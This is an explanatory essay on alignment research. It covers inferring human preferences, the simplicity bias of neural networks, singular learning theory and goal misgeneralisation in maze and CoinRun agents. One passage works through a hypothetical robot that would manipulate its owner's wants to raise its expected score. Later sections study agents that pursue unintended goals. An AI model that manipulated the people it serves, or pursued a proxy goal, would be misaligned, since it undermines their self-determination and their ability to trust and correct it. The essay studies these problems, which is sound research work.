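Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system can infer preferences only with normative assumptions about what counts as a goal or an error, which observation alone can't establish. They note that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions of this kind. For example, most observers see a preference when a shopper pays more for chocolate that tastes better, but a bias when she pays more because she has just written down a large number. In both cases her policy shows only that she pays more.

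Even an obvious inconsistency counts as an error only under an assumption about what the person values. A comment on Armstrong's post describes someone who trades tokens A and E for B, then B for C, then C for A, ending up with A but without E. This looks like a mistake if tokens are valuable only in themselves, but not if the person enjoys trading.

The assumptions can be quite specific. Owain Evans and colleagues modelled particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and inferred a person's biases and preferences together. Another method starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first attempt. Both methods add a criterion openly, so others can inspect and debate it.

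It is unclear how many assumptions a system would need. Another commenter on Armstrong's post argues that a few obvious ones would be enough. The commenter had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, and they think this is reason enough to discard any reward function under which they wanted the stabbing or did not care either way. Armstrong replies that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but many of the remaining ones are simpler than the intended one, so a programmer who keeps adding constraints ends up writing the intended one by hand. The commenter correctly points out that a single test can eliminate large groups of reward functions at once, but the greedy reading passes the knife test because it rewards making the sandwich.

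Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, without further assumptions. They also express the problem in terms of probability:

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. Behaviour gives evidence about R only once someone has supplied P(p), the prior over planners. The comparison with Hume is strongest when the robot has to call one of the owner's choices a mistake, because that means judging the choice by some standard. It is weaker for her wants, which most people regard as facts about her whether or not her behaviour reveals them. Armstrong disagrees, and says that no agent has values unless one makes strong assumptions about its rationality.

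If the robot is unsure about these assumptions, it may have a reason to manipulate the owner. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that she has reward function R. It gives a 1 per cent chance to a twisted version, which agrees with R unless the robot manipulates her, and then rewards whatever the manipulation makes her want. If the robot leaves her alone, it expects to score 60 under either version. If it manipulates her into wanting something very easy to provide, it expects to score 59.8 under R and 100 under the twisted version, for a weighted average of 60.2. A robot that maximises its expected score would manipulate her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet have a concept of mental integrity or self-determination.

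## Which functions neural networks prefer

The arguments about degenerate pairs and about agents inside Solomonoff's prior measure simplicity by the length of a computer program. Engineers do not train neural networks by searching for short programs, so these arguments apply to networks only if networks tend to learn functions that are simple in a similar sense. Researchers can test directly whether they do, and the answer may also help explain why large networks generalise well even though they can fit almost any labels.

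### Drawing networks at random

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies a task small enough to analyse closely. Each input is a string of seven bits, so there are 2⁷ = 128 inputs. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each input, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The network has 10 layers of 40 units and can express all of them.

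Before training, the team set the network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting functions. A function's prior, P(f), is the probability that a random draw produces it. The team also wrote each function as a string of 128 answers and measured its complexity, K, with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens files by finding repeated patterns. K is very low for the function that always answers 0 and high for a string with no pattern. The prior fell exponentially as K rose, roughly in proportion to 2^(−K).

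This rate matters because the number of functions grows with complexity at about the same rate, 2^K. There are about a million functions with a complexity of 20 and about 10³⁰ with a complexity of 100. If every function were equally likely, a random draw would almost never be simple. If each function has weight 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total weight. With a weaker bias, complex functions would still dominate. For example, if the weights were 2^(−K/2), the functions at level 100 would together be about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as likely as those at level 20.

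Earlier studies had found a similar bias but could not change it much, so they could not rule out that some other property of networks explained their success. Mingard and colleagues changed the bias by varying the spread of the random weights in a network with the tanh activation function, which squeezes every intermediate result into the range from −1 to 1. Similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers when the spread is small, but small differences grow from layer to layer when it is large, which physicists call a chaotic regime. At a spread of 1, the prior cancelled the growth in the number of functions with complexity. At a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered simple ones by so much that random draws were mostly complex.

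The team then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the test. On simple targets, the strongly biased networks made significantly fewer mistakes than the weakly biased ones. Over 1,000 random starts, the strongly biased networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, and the weakly biased ones usually learned a more complex one. On very complex targets, both did badly.

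Sterkenburg notes that the complexity measure here is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and that any predictor a computer can run corresponds to some computable description length. A suitable code can present any prior as a preference for simplicity, so it matters that Lempel-Ziv compression was not designed with networks in mind and that other measures gave similar results. The networks' bias therefore overlaps with what people ordinarily recognise as a pattern. Applying the result to the household robot would take another step, because measuring how well strings of bits compress does not establish which of the robot's two rules is simpler for its network.

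### Why simple functions take up more room

A single unit with two inputs shows how random parameters can favour simple functions. The unit outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, where each input is 0 or 1, and w₁, w₂ and b are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. There are 16 possible functions of two bits, and they occupy unequal shares of the parameter space. "Always yes" and "always no" each take up 13/48 of it, or 27 per cent. "Copy the first input" takes up 4 per cent, and "yes only if both inputs are 1" takes up 2 per cent. No setting produces "yes if exactly one input is 1".

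The unit always outputs yes if b is positive and the weights are not negative enough to cancel it, and many settings of the three numbers satisfy this. For the unit to output yes only when both inputs are 1, b must be negative, neither weight can outweigh it alone, and the two together must outweigh it. Few settings meet all these conditions.

Larger networks have more of this slack, because some parameters can make others irrelevant. The most common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit's total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero, and the weights leading out of it can take any value without changing the network's function.

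Suppose a network stores 100 parameters with 8 bits each, and a function needs particular values for only 20 of them because those 20 switch off the rest. That fixes 160 bits and leaves 640 free, so randomly drawn parameters produce the function with probability at least 2⁻¹⁶⁰. A function that needs an exact value for every parameter has probability 2⁻⁸⁰⁰. Solomonoff's prior favours short programs for a similar reason.

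If simple functions take up enough of the parameter space, a learner could skip gradient descent and draw random networks until one fits the data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) shows that the expected number of draws is at most 1/p, where p is the prior share of functions that fit. This number can be manageable when the target is simple.

### Whether training keeps the bias

Networks learn by gradient descent, which might favour different functions from random sampling. Mingard and colleagues tested this by predicting the complexity of trained networks from that of random ones. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the total prior by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would match all the training examples. For example, a function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs matches 64 random examples with probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about 1 in 850. The calculations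 use no information about gradient descent, but they reproduced the main trends in trained networks for several targets and training-set sizes, at both spreads.

This is good evidence that the prior has a large influence on what networks learn on this task. Changing the spread of the starting weights could also affect how training proceeds, but if the prior were unimportant, the prediction's success at both settings would be a coincidence. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, also argues from worked mathematical examples that the training method affects the result but is not the main cause of simplicity bias.

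The evidence is weaker for larger systems. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. In both cases, a larger spread of initial weights and more layers led to more mistakes on new images, as the theory would suggest. When the team replaced a quarter or half of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of networks strongly biased toward simple functions shrank. But the team could not calculate the full prediction for images. They claim to explain only why large networks generalise at all, not what makes one network better than another. They think much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the training method adds.

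### The parts that carry the bias

Only some neural network designs have this bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) gave networks of many designs random weights and plotted their outputs over a grid of inputs. They measured complexity in three ways, including compressibility and how rapidly the output rises and falls across the grid, and the measures largely agreed.

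Networks with ReLU activations produced simple functions almost every time, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply as either increased. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed every design towards simple functions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the intermediate results, made weight size nearly irrelevant. Multiplying intermediate results together raised complexity, and making the layers wider had no effect. A network built to have no preference among frequencies produced random functions that looked like white noise. It could be trained with gradient descent but was useless in practice.

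These results fit those of Mingard and colleagues, whose tanh networks lost much of their bias when the initial weights had a large spread. They also suggest that the people who chose the architecture set the tie-breaker, whether or not they intended to. Researchers adopted ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation because they worked well, and they usually explain that success by the way these components keep the numbers in a network within a workable range. The same components also produce the simplicity bias.

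In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether this inherited bias is the best one available. They had a program search for better activation functions and judged each one by how well new networks using it did on data held back from training. For an image classifier, a search that started from ReLU ended close to a smooth variant that engineers already use, and accuracy barely changed. But when networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the learned functions were more irregular and clearly improved accuracy.

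The team found similar improvements on tables of data, where a small difference in the input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Across 16 such datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split data by a series of yes-or-no questions, and learned activations closed the gap. On addition with numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock, networks with learned activations reached high accuracy about 10 times as fast as ordinary ones. In these areas the improved networks had learned more complex functions. The simplicity bias therefore seems well suited to recognising images, which guided much of the development of these designs, and less suited to several other tasks.

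### Shortcuts

A strong preference for simple functions can also lead a network to rely on the wrong feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) helped establish this concern, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) cites it among studies that link the bias to shortcuts and accidental correlations. The 2026 paper gives the example of a classifier that has to tell water birds from land birds. If most water birds in the training photographs have water behind them, the classifier can learn to rely on the background and will then misclassify a duck on a lawn.

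Researchers can create an exact tie of this kind by joining two images, such as a handwritten digit and a CIFAR photograph, so that either one is enough to predict the label. Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks on such pairs, and the networks relied entirely on the digit, the simpler image. When only the photograph predicted the label, their accuracy was no better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Trained on the same data, networks with one learned activation function relied more on the digit, while networks with another relied more on the photograph.

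This shows directly that a design choice can determine which feature a network relies on when the training data fit both equally well. But the program that shaped the activation functions used separate validation images in which only one half predicted the label, so someone still had to decide which half mattered and provide examples that separated the two. Even the networks steered towards the photograph came to rely mainly on the simpler feature if they were trained for long enough.

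### Whether more data washes the bias out

In Bayesian statistics, the influence of the prior usually fades as data accumulate. In a 2019 post, *Inductive biases stick around*, Evan Hubinger argued that the biases of neural networks do not fade like this when companies train on ever larger datasets.

His argument relies on a pattern called double descent. As a network is made larger while the training data stay fixed, its error on new data first falls, then rises around the size at which the network can just fit every training example, and then falls again. Networks beyond that size all have zero training error, so a better fit to the training data cannot explain the later improvement. Hubinger attributes it to the implicit prior of the architecture and training method. If that prior favours simplicity, a larger network can implement a simpler function than a smaller one does.

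Several readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that double descent appears only if engineers keep training long after the error on held-out data stops improving. Another noted that the argument assumes a fixed dataset and a larger model, and that enlarging the dataset for a fixed model should still reduce the influence of the bias. A third questioned the meaning of "simple", since evidence that networks favour smooth functions would not show that they favour short programs. A tall square wave takes few words to describe but is not smooth, whereas a random walk is smooth in the relevant sense but takes a very long description.

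The second objection is correct when the rules disagree on some of the training inputs. Suppose the prior favours a wrong rule over the right one by a million to one, the wrong rule fails on one input in 1,000, and 1 per cent of labels are mistakes. Each input on which the wrong rule fails will usually multiply the odds in favour of the right rule by 99. Four such inputs are enough to overcome the prior, and a learner can expect to see four in about 4,000 examples. But if two rules agree on every training input, as the household robot's do in an ordinary living room, more of the same data will not change the odds between them, and the bias will persist.

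Marty and colleagues tested how the choice of feature changes with the amount of data. They treat learning as compression, in which the total cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to correct its predictions:

L + N × D.

The cost of a rule is L + ND, where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of examples and D is the average number of extra bits per example. For example, a colour rule might have L = 100 and D = 0.3, a shape rule L = 3,000 and D = 0.1, and a watermark rule L = 50,000 and D = 0. The colour rule then has the lowest cost up to 14,500 examples, the shape rule from 14,500 to 470,000, and the watermark rule above 470,000.

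In the experiments, networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also predicted the answer, as did a small watermark that the network could use only by memorising many patterns. Both cues could stop predicting the answer outside the training data. Networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape as the dataset grew. In a separate experiment, they relied on shape at first and switched to the watermark with more data. Across all the settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

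More data therefore made the networks more reliable in one case and less reliable in the other. The simplicity bias was harmful when it favoured colour, but it kept the networks from relying on the watermark until they had enough data to learn it. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, probably because they could use two features at once. Marty and colleagues estimated L from how many examples a network needed to learn each feature on its own, so the theory can predict when a network will switch between features that someone has already measured, but it does not identify the simple features in advance.

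### The cost of complexity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, gives a more general account of how a bias can outweigh data. It studies the posterior over a network's parameters. For the region around a solution, it gives a cost of about

nL + k ln n,

where n is the number of examples, L is the solution's average loss, or error, on them, and k measures its effective complexity. The cost is minus the natural logarithm of the region's posterior weight (leaving out a term that all regions share), so the solution with the lowest cost is the most probable.

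The second term comes from the room around a solution. Suppose a model has a single parameter w and its loss exceeds the minimum by w². After n examples, a value of w has a weight proportional to e^(−nw²), so only values within about 1/√n of zero keep much weight. The logarithm of that width is −½ ln n, so the second term is ½ ln n. If the excess loss is w⁴ instead, the valley is flatter, the width shrinks only as n^(−1/4), and the second term is ¼ ln n. A flatter valley gives a lower k because the parameters can move further without raising the loss much, as they could in the unit that always answers yes.

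*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes k, the local learning coefficient, as the number of extra bits needed to narrow the parameters down to those with half as much excess loss. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, k is d/2, which gives the same penalty as the BIC. In a neural network, k can be much smaller because many parameter settings give the same function. The theory therefore measures simplicity by how low k is rather than by how few parameters there are.

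Suppose an exact solution has k = 500, and a rival has k = 100 but a loss 0.01 higher. The rival's penalty for errors is then 0.01n higher than the exact solution's, but its penalty for complexity is 400 ln n lower.

| Examples (n) | Rival's extra cost for errors | Exact solution's extra cost for complexity | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 3,684 | Rival |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 4,605 | Rival |
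| 500,000 | 5,000 | 5,249 | Rival |
| 550,000 | 5,500 | 5,287 | Exact solution |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5,526 | Exact solution |

The odds are even when 400 ln n = 0.01n, at about 530,000 examples. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference between these two terms. At 500,000 examples, the odds favour the rival by about e²⁴⁹ to 1, and at 550,000 they favour the exact solution by about e²¹³ to 1.

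A smaller difference in loss delays the switch. If one in 10,000 rooms in the household robot's training data has a half-finished jigsaw, and following the camera rule there adds 5 to the loss, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. With the same values of k, the camera rule would remain more probable until the robot had seen about 13 million rooms, about 1,300 of them with jigsaws.

If the two losses are exactly equal, the switch never happens. The lead of the solution with the lower k keeps growing, from 4,605 at 100,000 examples to 5,526 at a million. But under a prior based on program length, more data would not change the odds between two tied rules. Hubinger's conclusion is too weak for this case, because more data of the same kind would strengthen the bias.

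### What the formula assumes

The formula describes a Bayesian learner that weighs every parameter setting. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that the theory is exact for such a learner and does not directly cover gradient descent, which follows a single path and may never reach the most probable region. The formula also holds only for large n and under technical conditions on the shape of the loss around each solution. It leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior, that could delay or prevent a switch. Its usual form assumes that the examples are drawn independently from a single source.

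The values of k depend on both the data and the network, so 100 and 500 are not fixed properties of two behaviours. Researchers estimate k by randomly perturbing a trained network's parameters and measuring how much its loss rises. They can do this only for a solution they already have, so they cannot estimate the k of an ideally behaved system before anyone has trained one.

### A simpler rival to the intended behaviour

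*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that even perfect training data might not make a system behave as intended. In its example, developers write a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, which together single out one ideal behaviour. That behaviour alone has the lowest possible loss, but it may need many rules, edge cases and subtle moral distinctions, which would give it a high k. A rougher behaviour that satisfies the specifications in most cases could have a much lower k, and the posterior would favour it until there was enough data.

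This extends the usual worry about underdetermination to cases where the data do determine the answer. The mathematics supports the possibility, but how serious it is depends on numbers that nobody knows. With a trillion independent examples, a solution with an extra complexity of a million would still be preferred if it lowered the loss by more than about 0.00003. That reduction seems easy to achieve in common situations. But a mistake that adds 5 to the loss in one case in a million raises the average by only 0.000005, so the simpler behaviour would still be preferred. The argument is therefore strongest for rare situations, which can include those where a mistake does the most harm.

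It also assumes that the simpler behaviour is worse, which is not always true. In the watermark experiment, people wanted the simpler rule.

### From the theory to gradient descent

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that real training follows the theory. In that study, transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. Gradient descent first moved towards a simpler solution that generalised, with a low estimated k, then settled on a memorised solution with a higher one. The posterior would favour the two solutions in the same order as n grows, if more training steps have the same effect as more training examples.

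Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards, with regret in place of loss. They trained agents to reach a target on an 11-by-11 grid, where the target appeared in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. The agents first moved up and left at random, then headed for the corner and collected the target if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the target. Regret fell suddenly at each change of stage. Over 25 training runs, the average estimate of k rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

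The theory predicts these rising steps, but they are weak evidence for the formula, because almost any theory in which harder skills take longer to learn would predict something similar. The final stage is more informative. The estimated k gradually fell although the agents' behaviour hardly changed, so gradient descent seems to have kept moving towards flatter versions of the same solution. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the exact relationship between the posterior and gradient descent remains an open problem.

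Wang and Murfet provide stronger evidence from an intervention. They studied transformers that learned to classify strings of brackets. Two methods fit the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other only checks that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so they disagree about a string such as ")(". Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affected the k of each method, then changed the mix of examples to raise the k of one method. After retraining, the share of networks that used each method shifted as predicted. They say such experiments support but do not prove the hypothesis that gradient descent matches the posterior.

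Sometimes the bias is strong enough to stop a network from learning the right function. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes research on transformers that had to learn functions such as parity, which is whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. Parity is hard to learn in stages, because knowing all but one of those bits doesn't help predict the answer. The simplicity bias was so strong that the researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the transformers failed to learn.

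All these experiments used small networks that started from random parameters. Different solutions may be simple for a network that has already been trained on a large, varied dataset. Marty and colleagues suggest that such earlier training makes complex features easier to learn, so that a network can adopt them after seeing fewer new examples. This might help the network learn the intended behaviour sooner, but it could do the same for an unwanted behaviour that draws on the same knowledge.

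## Maze agents trained on ambiguous goals

An image classifier that relies on the wrong feature mislabels pictures. Similarly, an agent that learns from rewards can learn the wrong goal. The first experiments designed to demonstrate this problem, known as goal misgeneralisation, used the video game CoinRun.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only source of reward. Since the coin is always at the far right, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end require the same actions in every level.

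Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and reached the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin. An agent that runs right will still hit many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran straight past coins, so its small lead may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, an agent trained in the usual way scored almost the same.

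The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level rather than simply going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that agents could pass through, and the agents ran on through it all 114 times they reached it. The training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. The actor's behaviour therefore fits "go right" while the critic's estimates fit "be at the wall", even though both learned from the same levels.

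### Telling a wrong goal from a failure

An agent that gets stuck in a new level also earns no reward, but it has no unintended goal. To separate the two cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R), and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d).

The first sum runs over reward functions R that the agent might be pursuing, and the second over fixed rules d that have no goal. The weights η are priors. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is, on average, the larger of the two. In a small grid world, one agent kept going to where its goal had been during training, and the test gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that it was pursuing a goal. Another agent had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed, and its probability was only 7 per cent. Langosco and colleagues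 acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it is hard to choose a useful prior over goals.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be able to do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training. If the coin sat on a ledge too high for the agent to reach, running past it would be a failure of ability.

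### When a few counterexamples are enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in only 2 per cent of levels made the agents pursue the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins evenly over the last fifth of each training level, and their agents learned to collect coins anywhere.

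The training data alone do not explain this improvement. In a set of 100,000 levels, an agent could fit every level by memorising the 2,000 (2 per cent) where the coin had moved and going right in the rest. A vast number of other patchwork rules would also fit, but the agents learned to go for the coin. Inductive bias, which had favoured an unintended goal when the coin never moved, favoured the intended one once a few levels ruled out "go right".

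Other agents needed much more varied training to learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged that region. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

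In another game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth having. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes they spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys at the edge of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because agents came across them more often than they opened chests.

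Agents can also learn behavior that lies between two goals. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them, and let them pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters nearby. When these agents played 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed. They still collected some apples, but fewer than agents trained on longer games. Agents trained on 100-step games had encountered situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

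Shah and colleagues found one case in an existing system that had not been designed to demonstrate the problem. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and often had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it, even though it lost reward for each wrong sphere and could observe the loss.

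### Coloured shapes in a maze

Each of these experiments compares one intended goal with one or two rivals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) instead measured how agents trained to reach one object rank many others. Each agent was a small convolutional network that moved around randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes containing an object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

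The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), which makes 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black goal. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each use one colour channel, so the results would have mirrored those for red. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. For a later analysis they trained 190 more agents, and some of the mazes also held a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

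For the test, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and counted, over 100 episodes, how often the agent reached each one first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. They added the color green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. An agent "prefers" an object here if it reaches that object first more often than the other.

The training did not require these preferences to be consistent, because the agents earned rewards for reaching one object and never for ranking the others. Brown and Young checked for consistency by giving each object a single score per agent, like a chess player's Elo rating. With these scores, an agent that picks A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and B over C with odds of 2 to 1, must pick A over C with odds of 6 to 1. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly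 predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs.

Shape usually affected the rankings more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature and black had the weakest. The maze walls were black too, and agents trained on black objects mostly generalised by shape.

In the second stage of training, agents still valued features that had appeared only in their first goal. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and they valued the second goal's other feature much less than agents whose first goal had nothing in common with the second. Some agents performed no worse when the goal changed, because they already headed for objects that shared a feature with the old goal. Most agents ignored most objects, but those trained on a greater variety of colours and shapes pursued more of them.

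### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The ten numbers determine a value for each colour and shape, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. In a maze with objects a and b, the predicted chance of reaching a first is

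e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on a goal raises the chance of reaching it by gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed. An extra term, with weight τ, rewards some randomness and so stops the goal's value from rising without limit. Without a distractor, the value settles at 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the goal ends up worth 1.43, which corresponds to an 81 per cent chance of reaching it.

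The goal's colour and shape do not share this rise equally. If training continues until it settles, the value of any feature f changes by

(1/τ − v_g) × M(f, g) / M(g, g).

v_g is the goal's value before the stage began, so the bracket is the amount left to learn. M measures how strongly training on one thing affects the value of another. Each feature's entry with itself is 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and for pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Entries between different features can be negative; training on a cross, for instance, lowers the value of rings. For a whole object, the entries for its colour and shape are added together.

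### The same two goals in two orders

The fitted numbers show how order can matter. If an agent starts with every value at zero and learns to reach a red diamond, red receives 56 per cent of the 1.43 and rises to 0.80, while diamond receives the rest and rises to 0.63. Cross falls to −0.20 because its entries with red and diamond are negative.

The agent then trains on a red cross, which is already worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Only 0.83 is left to learn. A third of this goes to red, and the other 0.56 goes to cross, raising its value to 0.36. The value of diamond falls to 0.60. Although the agent trained on crosses last, it still values diamonds more than crosses.

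In the reverse order, cross gets 0.97 in the first stage and red gets 0.47. A red diamond is then worth 0.42. The second stage raises diamond only to 0.40 and lowers cross to 0.82. The table gives the final values for both orders, and for the same calculation with a blue diamond instead of a red one.

| Order of training | Final value of cross | Final value of diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.36 | 0.60 |
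| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 0.80 | 0.61 |

Offered a blue cross and a blue diamond, the first agent would choose the diamond about 56 per cent of the time and the second would choose the cross about 60 per cent of the time, excluding episodes in which they reach neither. The fitted model starts below zero, which makes the difference larger. When the goals have no feature in common, the agent would prefer the cross in either order. The real agents behaved similarly. When the goals shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. Order had no strong effect when the goals shared nothing.

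Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. Brown and Young based their approach partly on a 1972 model of this kind of learning.

### How well the model fits

The full model uses the same 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. Brown and Young score its predictions with a measure of error that would be zero if every predicted probability were right. The model's error is 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating all three outcomes as equally likely. No model that adds up feature values could have an error below 0.125, even with values fitted separately to each agent, so the full model achieves 89 per cent of the possible improvement. It picked the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of clear cases. When Brown and Young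 rescaled the results to leave out episodes in which the agent reached neither object, this figure fell to 79.0 per cent.

As a stricter test, Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the choices of agents with two. The error was 0.185, about half that of guessing. This is good evidence that the model captures something general about how these agents learn.

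They also tried simpler versions of the model. One that ignored everything before the last stage had an error of 0.204, so the earlier training matters. But one that treated both stages as simultaneous had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. The order of training can reverse a preference, as in the worked example, but it explains little of the overall variation. One reason may be that in half of the 96 two-stage sequences without distractors, the two goals share no features.

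The study is also limited because Brown and Young used one network design, one training method and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once, although the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for this. The model assumes that the values of colour and shape simply add together, which may be wrong for goals with a more complicated structure. Brown and Young also note that much longer training might weaken the effects of both salience and early learning.

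### Simple, salient or learned first

A bias toward simpler goals fits the CoinRun results fairly well. "Go right" is shorter than "find the coin and go to it", which is much shorter than "go right, with 2,000 exceptions". Even there, simplicity is not the only explanation, because an agent can make progress to the right at almost every step but collects only one coin per level.

The results with coloured objects are harder to describe as a preference for simplicity. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents went for the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more. If colour were simpler than shape in general, it should have mattered more in both experiments. A cross is also not obviously simpler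 than a diamond, nor is red obviously simpler than black. The preferred feature is better described as salient to that network in that maze, because salience can depend on details such as the colour of the walls.

Calling a feature simple if a network learns it quickly would make "simple" another word for "salient". Marty and colleagues did something similar when they estimated the length of a rule from the number of examples a network needed. This definition would let a defender of simplicity count crosses as simple, but researchers would have to train some agents before they could say which goal simplicity favours. They could calculate the compression measure that worked for functions of seven bits without training anything.

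The order of the two training stages also affects what the agents value. A Bayesian learner that treats both stages as evidence about one set of parameters reaches the same posterior in either order, so a prior that favours crosses or diamonds can't produce a preference for whichever came first. Order matters for the real agents because gradient descent starts the second stage from the parameters the first stage produced. An account of what they value therefore has to include their training history as well as the network's biases.

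The choice of a standard network, the black walls and the training schedule together determined whether the agents preferred crosses, though nobody set out to decide this. A household robot's developers could determine something more important in the same way. If the robot first learned to clear floors in a show home and then learned from its owner's approvals, clear floors would already earn most of those approvals. The robot would therefore make few errors in the second stage from which it could learn about jigsaws.

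### Toy agents and advanced systems

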